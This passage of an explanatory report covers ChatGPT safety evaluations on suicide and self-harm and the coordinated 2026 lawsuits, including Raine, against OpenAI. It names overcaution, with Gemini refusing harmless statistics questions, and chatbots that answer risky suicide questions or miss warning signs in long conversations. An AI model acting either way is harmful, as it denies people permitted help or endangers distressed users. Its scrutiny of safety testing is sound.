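OpenAI's figures suggest that its changes improved the model's answers. It reported in October 2025 that the updated GPT-5 gave an acceptable answer 91% of the time in more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5. That cut the share of unacceptable answers by about three-fifths. Clinicians found that the updated model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in similar conversations.

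The 91% came from an automated grader that checked answers against OpenAI's own description of good behaviour. Clinicians who reviewed answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so some of the marks would have changed with a different reviewer. The test used unusually hard cases, so multiplying 9% by 1.2 million people would not give a sound estimate of how many get a bad answer each week. Most importantly, nobody measured what happened to users afterwards.

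Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, made a similar complaint in The New York Times the next day. Two weeks earlier, Sam Altman, the chief executive, had announced that the company had dealt with the serious mental health problems and could relax its restrictions for adults. Adler called for proof and regular reports, pointing out that OpenAI had published the number of users in distress without figures from earlier months. Without those, readers can't tell whether 0.15% was an improvement. Even a series of figures would be hard to interpret, since the share of users who discuss suicide could rise because ChatGPT was harming people or because more people in trouble were turning to it for help.

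Outside testers have been less positive. On the day the Raines sued, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, published a study in which they asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Thirteen clinicians had first rated how risky each question would be to answer. ChatGPT never directly answered the questions in the highest-risk group, but it answered those in the group just below 78% of the time. Gemini answered only 20% of the time in that second group, but it refused some harmless questions about statistics too, so a lower rate wasn't necessarily a sign of better judgement.

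The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm and similar subjects to GPT-4o and GPT-5. It judged 52 of GPT-4o's answers harmful and 63 of GPT-5's, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect its update of 3 October and used the API, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards. Both points are fair, and they mean that the group's test and OpenAI's figures could both be accurate, because they describe different versions of the model.

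If Adam's parents are right, single questions are a poor test of what went wrong for him. In November 2025, Common Sense Media and researchers at Stanford published tests of longer conversations, in which testers posed as teenagers and gradually revealed symptoms. ChatGPT and three other chatbots often missed the warning signs, but handled direct statements about suicide much better. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported more than 95% reliability in its own test of long conversations. The two tests used different conversations and standards, so their results can't both be taken as the error rate a real teenager would face.

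In 2026 OpenAI began publishing test results for users under 18 in the reports that accompany its models, covering self-harm and eating disorders among other subjects. Regular results like these are at least part of what Adler asked for, and outsiders can compare them from one model to the next. Outsiders can no longer easily test the product that Adam used, because OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Developers still had access to the model at the time, but testing the model alone isn't the same as testing the app.

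### The court case in 2026

On 30 January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that the Raines' case be coordinated with other California lawsuits against OpenAI, so that one judge could manage them all. Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists *Raine* under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and reports that Murphy paused them until a trial judge took over.

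Not all of the consolidated ChatGPT lawsuits concern deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the lawyers' motion, which discusses eight of the cases. Five of the eight are about people who died, aged 16 to 48, only two of whom were minors. The under-18 principles would not have covered the three adults, whose families would have to rely on the general rule. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains that the court found that the lawsuits, which concern GPT-4o, share questions of law and fact.

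Coordination saves the parties from arguing about the same documents in separate courts, but it can delay the case of a family that sued early. On 4 August 2026, almost a year after the Raines filed, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). In October, Tech Justice Law announced three more suits in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

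The plaintiffs will share discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents. The most useful documents would be the drafts of the May 2024 rule and the messages about it. If clinicians had told OpenAI that cutting people off was dangerous, the family's claim about engagement would look much weaker. A memo about how refusals shortened sessions would strongly support that claim. Test results from before April 2025 could also show whether OpenAI knew that its safeguards weakened in long conversations while it was telling its model never to leave one.
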